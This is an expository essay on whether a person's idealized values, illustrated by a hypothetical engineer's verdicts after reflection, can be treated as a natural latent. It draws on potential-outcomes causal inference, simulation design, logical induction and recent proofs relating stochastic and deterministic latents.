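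Pearl also thought that Dawid's warning about unverifiable assumptions was "either empty or self-contradictory". He argued that a wrong assumption does no harm if the conclusions have no practical consequences, and that if they do, researchers can use those consequences to test the assumption. For example, Pearl reads the claim that aspirin cured a past headache as a prediction that aspirin will help the same person next time, which researchers can test by following people through many headaches.

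Pearl acknowledges that the test requires people to stay the same between headaches. *A Review of Causal Inference* (Liu, 2008) describes a similar condition, causal transience, under which an earlier treatment doesn't affect the response to a later one. A serious deliberation is supposed to have lasting effects, so it will usually violate this condition. Practical consequences don't always test the assumption behind them either. If someone gave away a tenth of Dana's income because she would supposedly have concluded A, the effects on the charity and her bank balance would be observable, but they wouldn't show whether she would have concluded A.

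Pearl's reply therefore works much better for aspirin than for deliberation. The wider dispute has continued. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid (2023) calls a newer approach by Pearl and others to treatment decisions "dangerously misguided".

### From single cards to decks

Rubin's framework assumes conditional excluded middle, and its great success might be a reason to believe that assumption. Lin develops this argument and then undermines it.

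Lin presents the framework as a card game. Nature deals each person a face-down card for each condition. One card has "if you took the treatment" on its back and either "cured" or "not cured" on its face. A second card works the same way for not taking it. A card turns over only if its condition comes true. Since every card has exactly one result on its face, the game assumes conditional excluded middle.

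The assumption matters in a method that contributed to the 2021 Nobel Prize in Economics. Researchers often can't force people to take a treatment, but they can offer it at random. Suppose 60% of the people offered a drug take it, 10% of those not offered it take it anyway, and nobody would take it only if not offered it. If everyone has a card for each situation, then 10% of people would take the drug in both cases and 40% would not take it in either case. The remaining 50%, whom economists call compliers, would take it only if offered.

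Suppose the offer raises the cure rate from 40% to 50%. If the offer affects the cure rate only by getting people to take the drug, the compliers must account for the whole increase. The drug therefore raises their cure rate by 10/50, or 20 percentage points. Joshua Angrist used the same reasoning to study how military service in the Vietnam era affected earnings, using the draft lottery in place of the random offer.

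Finding the compliers by subtraction requires everyone to belong to one of the groups, which conditional excluded middle guarantees. Many philosophers think we should believe whatever our best scientific theories can't do without, and have defended the existence of numbers on those grounds. The same reasoning would favour conditional excluded middle.

But Lin shows that the method works without it if we replace each card with a shuffled deck. If 80% of the cards in a patient's treatment deck read "cured", she would have an 80% chance of recovery, whether or not there is a fact about which card she would have drawn. The drug's effect on her is then the difference between the proportions of "cured" cards in her two decks. Compliance also becomes a matter of degree. In the example, everyone might have a 60% chance of taking the drug if offered it and a 10% chance otherwise.

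Lin proves that the same calculation, 10/50, still gives a meaningful answer. It is now an average of the drug's effects on individuals, weighted by how much the offer changes each person's chance of taking the drug. Researchers can drop the principle and keep their data and formula. In slides for a talk on the paper, Lin credits Robins and Greenland with an earlier version of the idea, which also replaced a fixed outcome with a probability. Lin leans towards Lewis but claims only to have made the principle optional, since Stalnaker's followers can accept the decks too.

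This weakens the case for insisting that Dana has a single card with a verdict on it, but it doesn't provide everything a natural latent requires. Lin's theorem concerns an average over a population, which depends only on the proportions in each deck. Mediation and redundancy also depend on whether two draws tend to match.

### Three readings of an unrun outcome

Suppose Dana would reach A in 70% of runs. What X₁ and X₂ have in common depends on how we read "would".

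Suppose, with Stalnaker, that each run has a definite verdict, and let X₁ and X₂ both be "the verdict Dana would reach if she reflected for six months". Each has 0.88 bits of entropy for someone who knows only the 70% probability. The two always match, so the verdict is a perfect natural latent over them, but only trivially, because X₁ and X₂ are the same variable under two names.

Beckers has proposed two ways of assigning probabilities to such claims. In this case, they give different probabilities that Dana would conclude A if she reflected *and* that she would conclude not-A if she reflected. One method assumes that each condition has a single outcome, so the probability is 0. The other evaluates the two claims separately and multiplies their probabilities, which gives 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Beckers compares the methods but leaves open which is better.

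A researcher who allows one outcome per condition must therefore give X₁ and X₂ different conditions, for example by reversing the order of the books. Each order then has its own definite verdict. If each verdict has a 70% probability of being A, their mutual information could be anywhere from 0 to 0.88 bits, depending on their joint distribution. Dana's two verdicts would either match or not, but no experiment could determine which.

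**A chance distribution.** We can instead drop the single verdict and keep only the chances, 70% for A and 30% for not-A. The possible cases are now the different ways a run might go. If an observer knows the chances and treats runs as independent draws, two runs agree 58% of the time by coincidence. Their verdicts have no mutual information, and the only natural latent is trivial. Verdict A is not the latent, even though Dana reaches it more often than not.

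Suppose an observer thinks Dana's chance of reaching A is either 70% or 30%, with each equally likely. One verdict reduces the observer's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.88 bits, and a batch of 100 runs reduces it to less than 0.001 bits. Over two such batches, her chance of reaching A is very nearly a perfect natural latent. But it is only a tendency, and it mediates perfectly only because the observer chose to model the runs as independent draws.

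Beckers argues that potential outcomes under different conditions must be independent of one another if the causal model leaves out nothing relevant. On that view, everything a natural latent explains comes from the observer's ignorance about Dana, just as it came from Carol's ignorance about her coin.

Dawid's own alternative to potential outcomes is close to this reading. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2021), someone with a headache needs only two probability distributions for how long it will last, one with aspirin and one without. Dawid calls these distributions hypothetical because they concern actions the person could still take, whereas a counterfactual contradicts what has already happened. A single future deliberation by Dana is hypothetical in his sense, but two deliberations from the same starting point are not, because beginning one rules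 out the other.

Dawid also denies that there is an objective distribution to find. A person could estimate the effect of aspirin from other people's headaches or from her own past ones, and might get different answers. Dana's 70% could similarly come from other engineers who read the same books, or from her own past changes of mind.

The third option is to define the deliberation as a fixed computation, a program with every input specified, as Christiano does. If such a program eventually stops, it has one output whether or not anyone runs it, just as a column of figures has a total before anyone adds it up. Conditional excluded middle is then uncontroversial, because the condition covers exactly one computation and that computation involves no randomness.

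The talk "Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation" (*Transcript*) responds to the concern that a fixed output may sound like fatalism. It treats choice as a kind of computation, and points out that adding up numbers really takes place even though the total is fixed in advance.

Variation between runs can come from a seed, a number that determines all the program's "random" events. Suppose 70% of seeds lead to A, and let X₁ and X₂ be the outputs for two particular seeds. If an observer could run the program on both seeds, the outputs would be known constants, and a latent would have nothing to explain. An observer unable to run it would be uncertain about a purely mathematical fact, and that uncertainty might make the two outputs dependent. If the observer knows the 70% figure and draws the seeds at random, the outputs are independent, as they are for known chances. Beckers regards the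 random-number generator inside a probabilistic program as an implementation detail that we should usually ignore, and ignoring it turns the seed-based reading back into a chance distribution.

The computation has the most clearly defined outcomes of the three, but they are the program's outcomes, not Dana's. The claim that Dana would have reached the same verdicts is still a claim about a deliberation she never carried out. For Dana, the chance distribution assumes the least, because it doesn't require a hidden fact about each run.

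### Whose outcome it would be

All three readings assume that the condition describes Dana. She would probably still be the same person after six months of reading, but she might not be after a thousand years with an enlarged memory. In that case, "what Dana would conclude" may be someone else's opinion.

Rubin's framework has a similar restriction. Liu explains it with an example from the statistician Paul Holland: "She did well on the exam because she is a woman." The framework compares one person's results under two conditions. Holland doesn't count being a woman as a cause in this sense, because changing it would change the person whose results we meant to compare. Coaching from a teacher does count, since the same student could have gone without it. Dana's six months of reading resemble the coaching, but it is much less clear that a thousand years of enhancement do.

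The condition can also be ambiguous. Suppose the procedure calls for a Dana without biases. We could remove her special concern for her own family, or we could count that concern among her values and keep it. The two Danas might well disagree about the 10%. As in the question about Bizet and Verdi, there are two ways to meet the condition and no reason to prefer either. A 70% chance can't represent this ambiguity, because no random event determines which Dana we meant. A programmer who implemented the procedure would have to choose between them.

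Changes to the person also affect what agreement between runs could mean. If X₁ and X₂ come from two very different successors of Dana, comparing them is more like comparing Dana with Ben, which removes what is particular to her. The procedure might also turn everyone into much the same kind of being, in which case all the runs might end at A whoever started them. One precaution is to record verdicts throughout a run as well as at the end. Agreement between Dana's runs after six months, while she is still recognizably herself, is better evidence about her than agreement that appears only after several centuries.

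## Choosing a probability distribution over the outcomes

Mediation and redundancy are properties of a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. A researcher therefore needs to know how likely each pair of verdicts is, not just how likely Dana is to reach verdict A under each of two conditions. Nobody can observe these pairs, because Dana can't deliberate twice from the same starting point.

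### Known frequencies and an unknown joint

Imagine a study of 1,000 engineers like Dana. A coin flip decides whether each of them reads the case for demanding duties first or last, and half of each group concludes A. Even if we take both 50% figures as exact, they leave all of these possibilities open:

| Would conclude A in both orders | Verdicts match | Mutual information | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
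| 50% | 100% | 1 bit | The verdict |
| 45% | 90% | 0.53 bits | No exact one |
| 25% | 50% | 0 bits | Only a trivial one |
| 0% | 0% | 1 bit | The verdict in either order, which reveals the other |

The mutual information can be anything from 0 to 1 bit, and a larger study wouldn't narrow the range, because each new participant contributes only one verdict. A natural latent doesn't require a person's two verdicts to agree. In the bottom row, everyone would reverse her verdict if she read the books in the other order, so an observer could work out either verdict from the other.

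Small changes in the joint distribution also matter a great deal. In an example from *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a 2026 forum post, two fair bits are identical except that 1% of the time an independent coin flip replaces the second. The mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955 bits, but the information that an observer could recover with certainty from either bit alone falls from 1 bit to 0. With one verdict per engineer, a researcher can't tell whether a mismatch is rare, common or impossible.

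Lopsided frequencies narrow the range of possible joint distributions. If 95% of each group concluded A, at least 90% of people would conclude A in both orders. The mutual information between the two verdicts could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.29 bits. So a study can show that most people would reach the same verdict in both orders without showing that one verdict carries any information about the other.

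### Cross-world assumptions

Nobody can observe all of a person's potential outcomes at once (De Lara, 2023, *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*). Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Many causal questions don't require a joint distribution over the potential outcomes. Dawid points out that the average difference between two potential outcomes depends only on their separate averages, while the average ratio depends on how they vary together. Suppose each of two reading orders leads half of people to give 5% of their income and the other half to give 20%. The average difference between a person's two figures is zero however the figures are paired. The average ratio of the first figure to the second is 1 if they always match, about 1.56 if they are independent and about 2.13 if they never match. Mutual information,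 like the average ratio, depends on how the two figures vary together.

Dawid's framework does not require a joint distribution over the outcomes of different treatments. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, note that his distributions for different treatments need not share a probability space, meaning a common set of possible cases. Without a shared space, the probability that the two verdicts match is undefined. Looking for a natural latent therefore requires assuming more than Dawid thinks is needed to decide on a treatment.

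A cross-world assumption fills the gap by relating what would happen to the same person under conditions that can't both hold. For example, assuming that a treatment changes everyone's response by the same amount makes the two potential responses perfectly correlated. Pearl's formula, y = f(x, u), also connects the two responses, because the background factors u stay the same when x changes.

But the formula doesn't determine how often a person's verdicts in the two orders match. Two models can both predict the study's results perfectly but give different match rates. Let u be a random number between 0 and 1. In the first model, a person concludes A in either order if u is below 0.5, so her verdicts always match. In the second, she concludes A when the demanding case comes first if u is below 0.5, and when it comes last if u is above 0.5, so her verdicts never match.

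Someone must also decide what stays the same between the worlds. In De Lara's example, two analysts ask how a job applicant's score would change if the applicant's gender had been different. One lets work experience change along with gender and the other holds it fixed, so they get different answers from the same data. An analyst of Dana's case must similarly decide whether she would also have had different friends if she had read the books in a different order.

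Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, consider a trial of smoking, high blood pressure and heart attacks. The "pure direct effect" of smoking is the effect it would have if it could not change a person's blood pressure. No experiment on those three variables measures this effect, but it can be calculated in Pearl's model, which makes the untestable assumption that the unobserved influences on each variable are independent of those on the others. Robins and Richardson construct a case in which this calculation gives the wrong answer even though every prediction that experiments on the three variables could check is correct. A calculated mutual information between Dana's two verdicts could be wrong in the same way.

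They don't conclude that such quantities are meaningless. Weaker assumptions can still give informative bounds, and an experiment that manipulates additional variables can sometimes measure what the original experiment couldn't. They also point out that even ordinary experiments rely on untestable assumptions, such as that the intervention changes only what it is supposed to.

### Principal stratification

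Another approach, principal stratification, treats the unobserved pair of outcomes as a fact about the person. Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced it in 2002. It sorts people into groups (strata) by their potential outcomes under every condition. With two reading orders, there are four groups: people who would conclude A in either order, in neither order, only if the demanding case came first, or only if it came last. The compliers in the drug trial are one such group.

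A person's stratum is a latent variable that describes how she would respond to reflection, so it seems like a promising candidate for her idealized value. It mediates perfectly between her two verdicts, but only because it contains both of them. It is redundant only if each verdict reveals it, which in practice means that nobody's verdict depends on the reading order.

Researchers often estimate the sizes of the groups by assuming that one of them is empty. The drug trial assumed that nobody would take the drug *only if not offered it*. The equivalent here is that nobody would conclude A only if the demanding case came last. Since both orders lead 50% of people to A, nobody can then need the demanding case first either. Everyone's verdicts match, and the mutual information is exactly 1 bit. (If the figures were 60% with the demanding case first and 50% with it last, the same assumption would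 give 0.61 bits.)

In the 50–50 case, one assumption about people nobody can identify has therefore produced a perfect natural latent. The assumption isn't very plausible, since some readers probably resist a demanding argument when they read it first but accept it after several gentler ones.

### What a resettable simulation changes

If a researcher saves the state of a simulated Dana and runs the program twice from that state with independent random seeds, the two outcomes are independent given the state, so the saved state is an exact mediator by construction. The researcher can estimate the joint distribution by repeating this for many simulated people and counting how often each pair of verdicts occurs.

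Running each simulated person twice resolves an ambiguity that single runs leave open. If half of all simulated verdicts are A, perhaps half the people always conclude A and the rest never do, or everyone has a 50% chance. Two runs per person would match every time in the first case and half the time in the second. When both runs follow the same procedure, independent seeds also rule out the bottom row of the table, because the runs can't disagree more often than they would by chance. If a person's chance of concluding A is θ, the chance that both runs end in A is the average of θ² over all the people, which is never less than the square of the average θ. Runs with different reading orders could still disagree more often than chance, because the people most likely to conclude A in one order might be the least likely to in the other.

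The researcher chose to make the seeds independent. If two runs of the same procedure shared a seed, they would always match, so the choice of seeds alone can create mutual information between runs, even though it doesn't change the distribution of any single run. Engineers often reuse seeds deliberately to compare two designs under the same random conditions.

It is unclear which design is right for the real Dana. If her friend falls ill in the third month, the illness would probably have happened whichever book she read first, so it should be the same in both runs. A remark at a seminar she attended only because of the first book would have no counterpart in the other run. A careful simulation could keep the illness and vary the remark, but its designer would still have to decide which chance events should be the same in both runs. Running it a million times would estimate the simulated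 joint distribution precisely but provide no evidence about whether that decision was right.

When the state is saved matters for a similar reason. If it is saved after the friend's illness, the illness influences every run, and its effects could be mistaken for part of Dana's character. Saving states from several months would help to separate the two.

### Frequencies and uncertainty

As with Carol's coin, a latent has something to explain only if outcomes vary or somebody is uncertain about them. The most familiar source of variation is a population, where a researcher draws a person at random, runs that person's deliberation twice and records both outcomes. The probabilities are then frequencies, and a latent describes differences between people. The probabilities can also represent one observer's beliefs, as they do for Wentworth and Lorell, who define natural latents within an agent's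 own model. The observer can be uncertain about Dana in particular or about how people in general respond to reflection.

An observer's beliefs affect how good a latent can be. The earlier observer thought Dana's chance of reaching A was either 70% or 30%, and a large batch could tell these apart. Suppose the observer instead considers every chance between 0 and 1 possible. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, another forum post from 2026, analyses this case using a die of unknown bias. After one long batch of rolls, a second batch of the same length adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however long the batches are. This is because doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate, which adds ½·log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits.

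The post measures redundancy error by that extra half bit. The stricter definition gives a larger error, because no finite batch determines the bias exactly. Allowing some mediation error reduces the redundancy error, but for two normally distributed outcomes that are very highly correlated, no latent can reduce both errors below about a fifth of a bit. Dana's batches could therefore have a nearly perfect natural latent for one observer and a permanently flawed one for another, depending on which chances each thought possible beforehand.

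### A value on which everyone converges

Suppose everyone who reflects for long enough concludes, in every run, that cruelty for fun is wrong. This would be close to the best possible evidence of a shared idealized value. But across the population, the outcomes of any two runs would be constant, so they would have zero entropy and no mutual information. A test for correlation between runs would find none, just as it would if a separate coin flip decided each run.

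Near-unanimity causes a related problem. If 99% of people always condemned cruelty and 1% never did, the verdicts from two runs by the same person would have 0.08 bits of mutual information, and their natural latent would be whether that person was one of the dissenters. A researcher who reported only correlations would miss what nearly everyone agrees on, so they would also need to report the verdict frequencies.

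Suppose instead that an observer knows everyone would converge but considers either verdict equally likely. The common verdict then has 1 bit of entropy and any single run reveals it, so it is a perfect natural latent over the runs. The observer in the charity example was similarly unsure whether people accept a duty.

The drawback is that the bit disappears once the observer learns the answer. An observer who is already 99% sure has only 0.08 bits left to learn. Because the size of the latent depends on the observer's beliefs, it makes sense to fix them before any runs and state them openly.

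Pooling many questions does not remove the need to choose a prior, because the result depends on how the questions are worded. A researcher could draw a question at random from a list of 100, record two people's answers, and measure the mutual information between them. If everyone answers yes to every question, the mutual information is zero. Rewriting half the questions as their negations changes those answers to no and raises the mutual information to 1 bit, although nobody's values have changed.

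### Uncertainty about a fixed computation

The remaining option is to fix the program and the seed and be uncertain only about the output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes this from ordinary uncertainty, such as knowing which program a computer is running but not its input, which could depend on an unseen coin toss. Here the uncertainty is like that of someone who knows a program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even but hasn't worked out the answer.

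Standard probability theory can't represent uncertainty about the digit. If a mathematical statement is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, and a conclusion must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian reasoner would therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) likewise concludes that coherent distributions can't express uncertainty about what computations output. For a perfect Bayesian reasoner, the verdict of a fully specified simulated Dana would have zero entropy even if the program took longer than the age of the universe to run.

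Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner with limited computing power. Each mathematical statement is like a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this standard. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, for example, a logical inductor learns to give about a 10% probability to each being a 7.

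A logical inductor could give 50% to "this program ends in A with seed 1" and almost 50% to "it ends in A with both seed 1 and seed 2". The outcomes would then have nearly 1 bit of mutual information, and a value that every run converged on would be detectable. As before, this would not last, because in the limit the inductor gives probability 1 to every provable statement, including the output of any program that eventually stops. It can also learn a pattern like universal convergence much sooner. If a long list of programs all end in A, it comes to give A a high probability for each new one well before anyone could finish running it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician Hardy coming to trust Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough earlier ones.

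The mathematics of natural latents doesn't fully apply to a logical inductor either, because the bound ε_med + 2ε_red requires probabilities that obey the usual rules exactly. A logical inductor's probabilities come closer to obeying those rules over time, but on any particular day its probabilities for the four pairs of verdicts might not add up to 1.

It can also be hard to tell from feedback whether a reasoner's probabilities are good. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's probabilities are unbiased if the frequency of true statements converges, or if the inductor gets good feedback about earlier statements. They also give an example in which one unpredictable digit determines the truth of a whole block of statements, and the blocks grow from 10 statements to 100, then 1,000 and so on. A reasoner who gives each statement 50% is right to do so but will look badly wrong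 for long periods. Dana's runs could behave like this if one unknown fact about human reflection determined the results of thousands of them at once. Garrabrant and colleagues' guarantees are also asymptotic, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. Logical induction makes sense of a probability for a verdict that nobody has computed, but it gives no practical way to calculate that probability.

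### When two observers need the same distribution

Wentworth and Lorell's translation guarantee requires Alice and Bob to make identical predictions, a premise that they call agreement on observables:

P[X = x | Alice's model] = P[X = x | Bob's model] for all x

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* introduces natural latents with two agents who give roughly the same odds on any bet they can define precisely. Measuring a gas would settle a bet about it, but no one can ever settle a bet on whether Dana's verdicts would match in both reading orders.

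Suppose Alice thinks every engineer's two verdicts would match, and Bob thinks they are independent. Both predict the results of the 1,000-person study perfectly. Alice's natural latent is the verdict, with 1 bit of entropy, and Bob's is a constant. He can't translate her latent into his terms, and no amount of data from people who each deliberate once would settle their disagreement.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that two agents whose distributions nearly agree can still have very different natural latents. For example, a channel might either copy a million random bits from X₁ to X₂ or output a million unrelated ones. One agent is almost certain that it copies and the other is almost certain that it doesn't, but each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. About 50 bits of evidence would turn either agent's opinion into the other's, which is very little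 compared with the million bits in the message. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the whole message and the second's is empty. Each latent has an error of only about a billionth of a bit under its own agent's distribution.

Some commenters doubted that this was a flaw, since a short scientific paper can rightly change how an expert sees a whole system. A single transmission over a real channel would supply far more than 50 bits of evidence. But Dana's deliberations are never run, so they provide no such evidence, and Alice and Bob could stay on opposite sides indefinitely.

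### What survives disagreement

The theorem still holds within any one joint distribution, so Alice and Bob can agree that if the verdicts always match, the natural latent is the verdict, and that if the verdicts are independent, the only natural latent is trivial. A commenter on the tiny-mixtures post suggested that realistic agents would reason this way, with a separate latent and a probability for each hypothesis. Alice and Bob would then disagree about one probability but still fully understand each other's concepts.

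A latent might also be natural under every model that anyone takes seriously. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* considers weighted mixtures of several models. If a latent remains approximately natural however the weights change, it is approximately natural under each model separately. In the post's example, adding a model that just returns random prices to a set of share-price models destroys this robustness.

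Bob's model has the same effect here because it treats the verdicts as independent. A constant then mediates between them perfectly, so by the central theorem no redundant variable can have more than 2ε_red bits of entropy, and nothing informative can be natural for both Alice and Bob. The method is useful only among people who already accept that the verdicts are related but disagree about how.

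The tiny-mixtures post also offers a partial repair, constructing a latent by randomly redrawing each variable given the others. The two agents' latents then imply fairly similar things about the outcomes, though the bound on the difference loosens as the number of variables grows. Using only two batches would limit this loosening. But the bound also depends on how far apart the agents' distributions are, and by the usual measure Alice's and Bob's are infinitely far apart, because she gives zero probability to a mismatch that he expects half the time.

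Another approach removes the agents' probabilities. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* defines mediation and redundancy by the lengths of the shortest programs that reproduce the data. If two agents each find a natural latent in this sense, a short program can convert either one into the other. This version also handles universal convergence better. If every deliberation ended in the same long essay, the frequency distribution over outcomes would have zero entropy, but the essay would still take many bits to describe. However, both agents need the same data, background knowledge and reference computer, and deliberations that haven't been run provide no data to compress.

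Alice and Bob could use a simulator to define the distribution, agreeing in advance on a program, a set of starting states, a rule for choosing seeds and a format for the outcomes. They could then settle their bets, and enough runs would bring their predictions together, as measurements do for a gas. The guarantee would apply only to the simulator's outcomes, so Bob could accept them all and still deny that the real Dana's verdicts would match.

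## Testing samples for a shared variable

Suppose a researcher has simulated 1,000 engineers like Dana, running each of them many times from the same saved state with independent seeds. At the end of every run, she asked whether the engineer ought to give at least 10% of her income. She now has a large table of yeses and noes, and can test it for a natural latent in five steps:

1. Code the outcomes. She puts each run's final record into one of a few categories, using rules she wrote before seeing any runs.
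2. Form batches. She divides each engineer's runs at random into two or three groups and treats each group as one variable. A group can contain a single run.
3. Propose a latent. This is a rule that gives each engineer a value, such as "the majority verdict in her first batch".
4. Estimate the mediation and redundancy errors in bits, along with the total information that the batches share. She should do this with engineers she didn't use when choosing the rule.
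5. Compare the results with a null, which is a version of the data in which any connection between an engineer's batches has gone.

The batches have to come from separate runs because the early and late halves of a single run both depend on whatever happened to the engineer at the start, even though splitting one run would take less work. Wentworth and Lorell describe the same effect in Markov chains. If part of the state almost never changes, that part is an approximate natural latent between an early state and a late one. In a deliberation, it might be the engineer's lasting memory of a friend's remark from the first week.

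*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* offers a shortcut for finding a good rule, which can otherwise take a lot of searching. Among latents that have a given entropy and depend only on the data, both errors are lowest for the latent that maximizes the sum of its mutual information with each batch. The researcher can then vary the entropy. At zero entropy, the latent is a constant, and its mediation error equals all the information the batches share. As the entropy rises, the mediation error of the best latent falls and its redundancy error grows.

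To build a null distribution, she can pair each engineer's first batch with a different engineer's second batch and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for a rule. By doing this a thousand times, she can see how much shared information her method finds when there is none specific to an engineer. To check mediation, she should instead swap second batches only between engineers with the same value of the latent, which keeps the dependence that the latent explains and removes the rest. If the mediation error in the original data is no larger than in the shuffled data, she has found no leftover dependence, though a small study could easily have missed some.

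### A settled view reported with noise

Suppose every engineer has a settled view V, equally likely to be yes or no, and each run reports it wrongly 10% of the time. One run's report X then leaves H(V|X) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about V. Two runs' reports match 82% of the time and share 0.320 bits of information. These figures are the same as for the witnesses to the coin behind the screen.

V mediates perfectly between two runs, but its redundancy error is 0.469 bits, more than the 0.320 bits the runs share. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, 2026) points out that two other latents are available for any pair of variables. One is a constant, whose only error is that it fails to explain the 0.320 shared bits. The other is a copy of the first run, which mediates perfectly but leaves an observer of the second run with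 0.680 bits of uncertainty. The constant has the smallest total error of the three but contains no information, so a test on single runs finds nothing useful, even though V exists and influenced every verdict.

Batches do much better. The majority of 11 runs is wrong only if at least six of them misreport V, which happens about three times in 10,000. The remaining uncertainty about V is 0.004 bits. (The exact count of yeses would reduce it to 0.0015 bits, because a narrow majority is a warning that the batch may be wrong.)

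| | Single runs | Majorities of 11 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Information that two variables share | 0.320 bits | 0.993 bits |
| Uncertainty about V after seeing one | 0.469 bits | 0.004 bits |
| Total error of a constant | 0.320 bits | 0.993 bits |
| Total error of copying the first variable | 0.680 bits | 0.007 bits |

The researcher never observes V, but she can use the first batch's majority as her latent, with a total error of 0.007 bits. Harwood shows that if a latent depends only on X₁ and X₂, its redundancy errors can't exceed H(X₂|X₁) and H(X₁|X₂). When two batches nearly determine each other, every such latent will have low redundancy errors, so the mediation error distinguishes good latents from bad ones.

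Constants and copies aren't always the best candidates. A reader of Harwood and Gillen's post described two strings of bits that always match in their first half and are random in their second. Suppose the researcher asks ten questions, and the runs always match on the first five answers and are random on the rest. A constant and a copy then each have an error of 5 bits, but the first five answers are a perfect natural latent.

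### A test with three variables

A third run gives the researcher a way to test for a latent without proposing one. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ means "there exists", Wentworth and Lorell suggest looking for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. With three runs per engineer, the researcher estimates

I(X₁;X₂|X₃), I(X₁;X₃|X₂) and I(X₂;X₃|X₁)

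and hopes that all three are close to zero.

In the example with 10% noise, someone who has seen only X₃ has 0.680 bits of uncertainty about X₁. Suppose she then sees X₂. If it agrees with X₃, which happens 82% of the time, X₁ will match them both with probability 89%, and 0.499 bits of uncertainty remain. If it disagrees, X₁ is as unpredictable as a coin flip. The average is

0.82 × 0.499 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.589 bits

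so X₂ has provided 0.680 − 0.589 = 0.091 bits that X₃ did not. By symmetry, all three errors are 0.091 bits. That may sound small, but it is more than a quarter of the 0.320 bits that two runs share. With majorities of 11 runs, each error falls to 0.003 bits, while the shared information rises to 0.993 bits.

Three unrelated coin flips also pass this test, with errors of exactly zero, because there is no dependence between them to mediate. The researcher therefore needs to check that the runs share information before she treats small errors as evidence of a shared variable.

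### Stochastic and deterministic latents

When three runs pass the test, any one of them is a kind of natural latent over the other two. But it may not satisfy redundancy as defined so far, which requires H(Λ|Xᵢ) to be small. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses "deterministic" for latents that meet this strict condition. A "stochastic" natural latent only has to meet a weaker one:

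I(Λ;X₂|X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ≤ ε

Stochastic redundancy requires that, once one variable is known, the other adds almost no information about the latent, though some uncertainty about the latent may remain. In the single-run example, one run leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about V, which is the deterministic redundancy error. A second run would resolve 0.211 bits of that, less than half, which is the stochastic redundancy error.

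A reader of the 2025 post explained the difference with temperature, a foggy mirror and goose pimples. After you look at the mirror, your skin tells you almost nothing more about the temperature, but you still don't know exactly what it is. Temperature is therefore a stochastic latent over the mirror and your skin. Whether it is warm or cold enough to fog the mirror is a deterministic one, because either observation reveals it. (Another reader noted that this works only if fog and goose pimples appear at about the same temperature.)

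Every deterministic natural latent is also stochastic. If the errors are exactly zero and a stochastic latent exists, then a deterministic one exists too, because the stochastic latent is just the value on which the variables always match, with irrelevant noise added. This implication is much harder to prove when the errors are nonzero, as they will be in real data. The implication matters here because the three-variable test finds stochastic latents, whereas the strict uniqueness result, that two people's latents must determine each other, requires deterministic ones.

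### How the 2025 proof failed

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof, and that August they published their own. The mirror example shows how the proof was supposed to work. It first replaces the temperature with a random guess at the temperature based only on the mirror. Goose pimples then add nothing to what the mirror reveals about the guess, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. Next, the proof adjusts the latent until no error can be reduced without increasing another. Finally, it merges all values of the latent that imply the same probabilities for the mirror. They showed that the resulting latent is nearly deterministic.

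Wentworth and Lorell relied on one of their earlier theorems to show that the random guess was nearly as good a latent as the original temperature. Harwood and Gillen set out to study that theorem's proof and tighten its bound, but after about 20 hours they discovered that the theorem was false. The proof used an approximation that is accurate when the differences between two distributions are small compared with the probabilities involved. But the proof shrank the probabilities as fast as the differences, so the approximation never became accurate. In Harwood and Gillen's first counterexample, the error was more than ten times the quantity it should have been compared with. With Lorell's help, they found others in which the error grew without limit.

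The conjecture still looked true. Harwood and Gillen searched numerically for the largest ratio between the total error of the best deterministic latent and that of the best stochastic one. For two yes/no variables, the largest they found was about 1.82. For variables with three values, the largest ratios were mostly around 1.79, except in a few cases where the search got stuck. They had no good idea how to prove the conjecture in general, and guessed that an automated theorem prover might do so within a year or two.

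Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell released a proof after about a month of work with language models. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that for any two variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. The failed proof had given a constant of 9. Lorell considered the new argument too ugly to write out in prose. With a little extra code, the proof also established a separate Lean statement of the conjecture that someone else had already written.

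Anthropic's model Claude Fable then helped lower the constant to 698, and a later proof lowered it to 96. The constant must be at least about 1.95, so Harwood and Gillen's search had missed the worst cases. Lorell expects the true value to be around 2 to 5. Another Lean proof extends the result to any number of variables, with a constant that depends on that number.

### What a constant of 96 guarantees

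To guarantee a deterministic latent with a total error below 1 bit, the summed stochastic errors must be below 1/96, or about 0.01 bits. Even then, the guarantee is weak for a yes/no question, because two yes/no variables share at most 1 bit, so the error of a constant latent never exceeds 1 bit.

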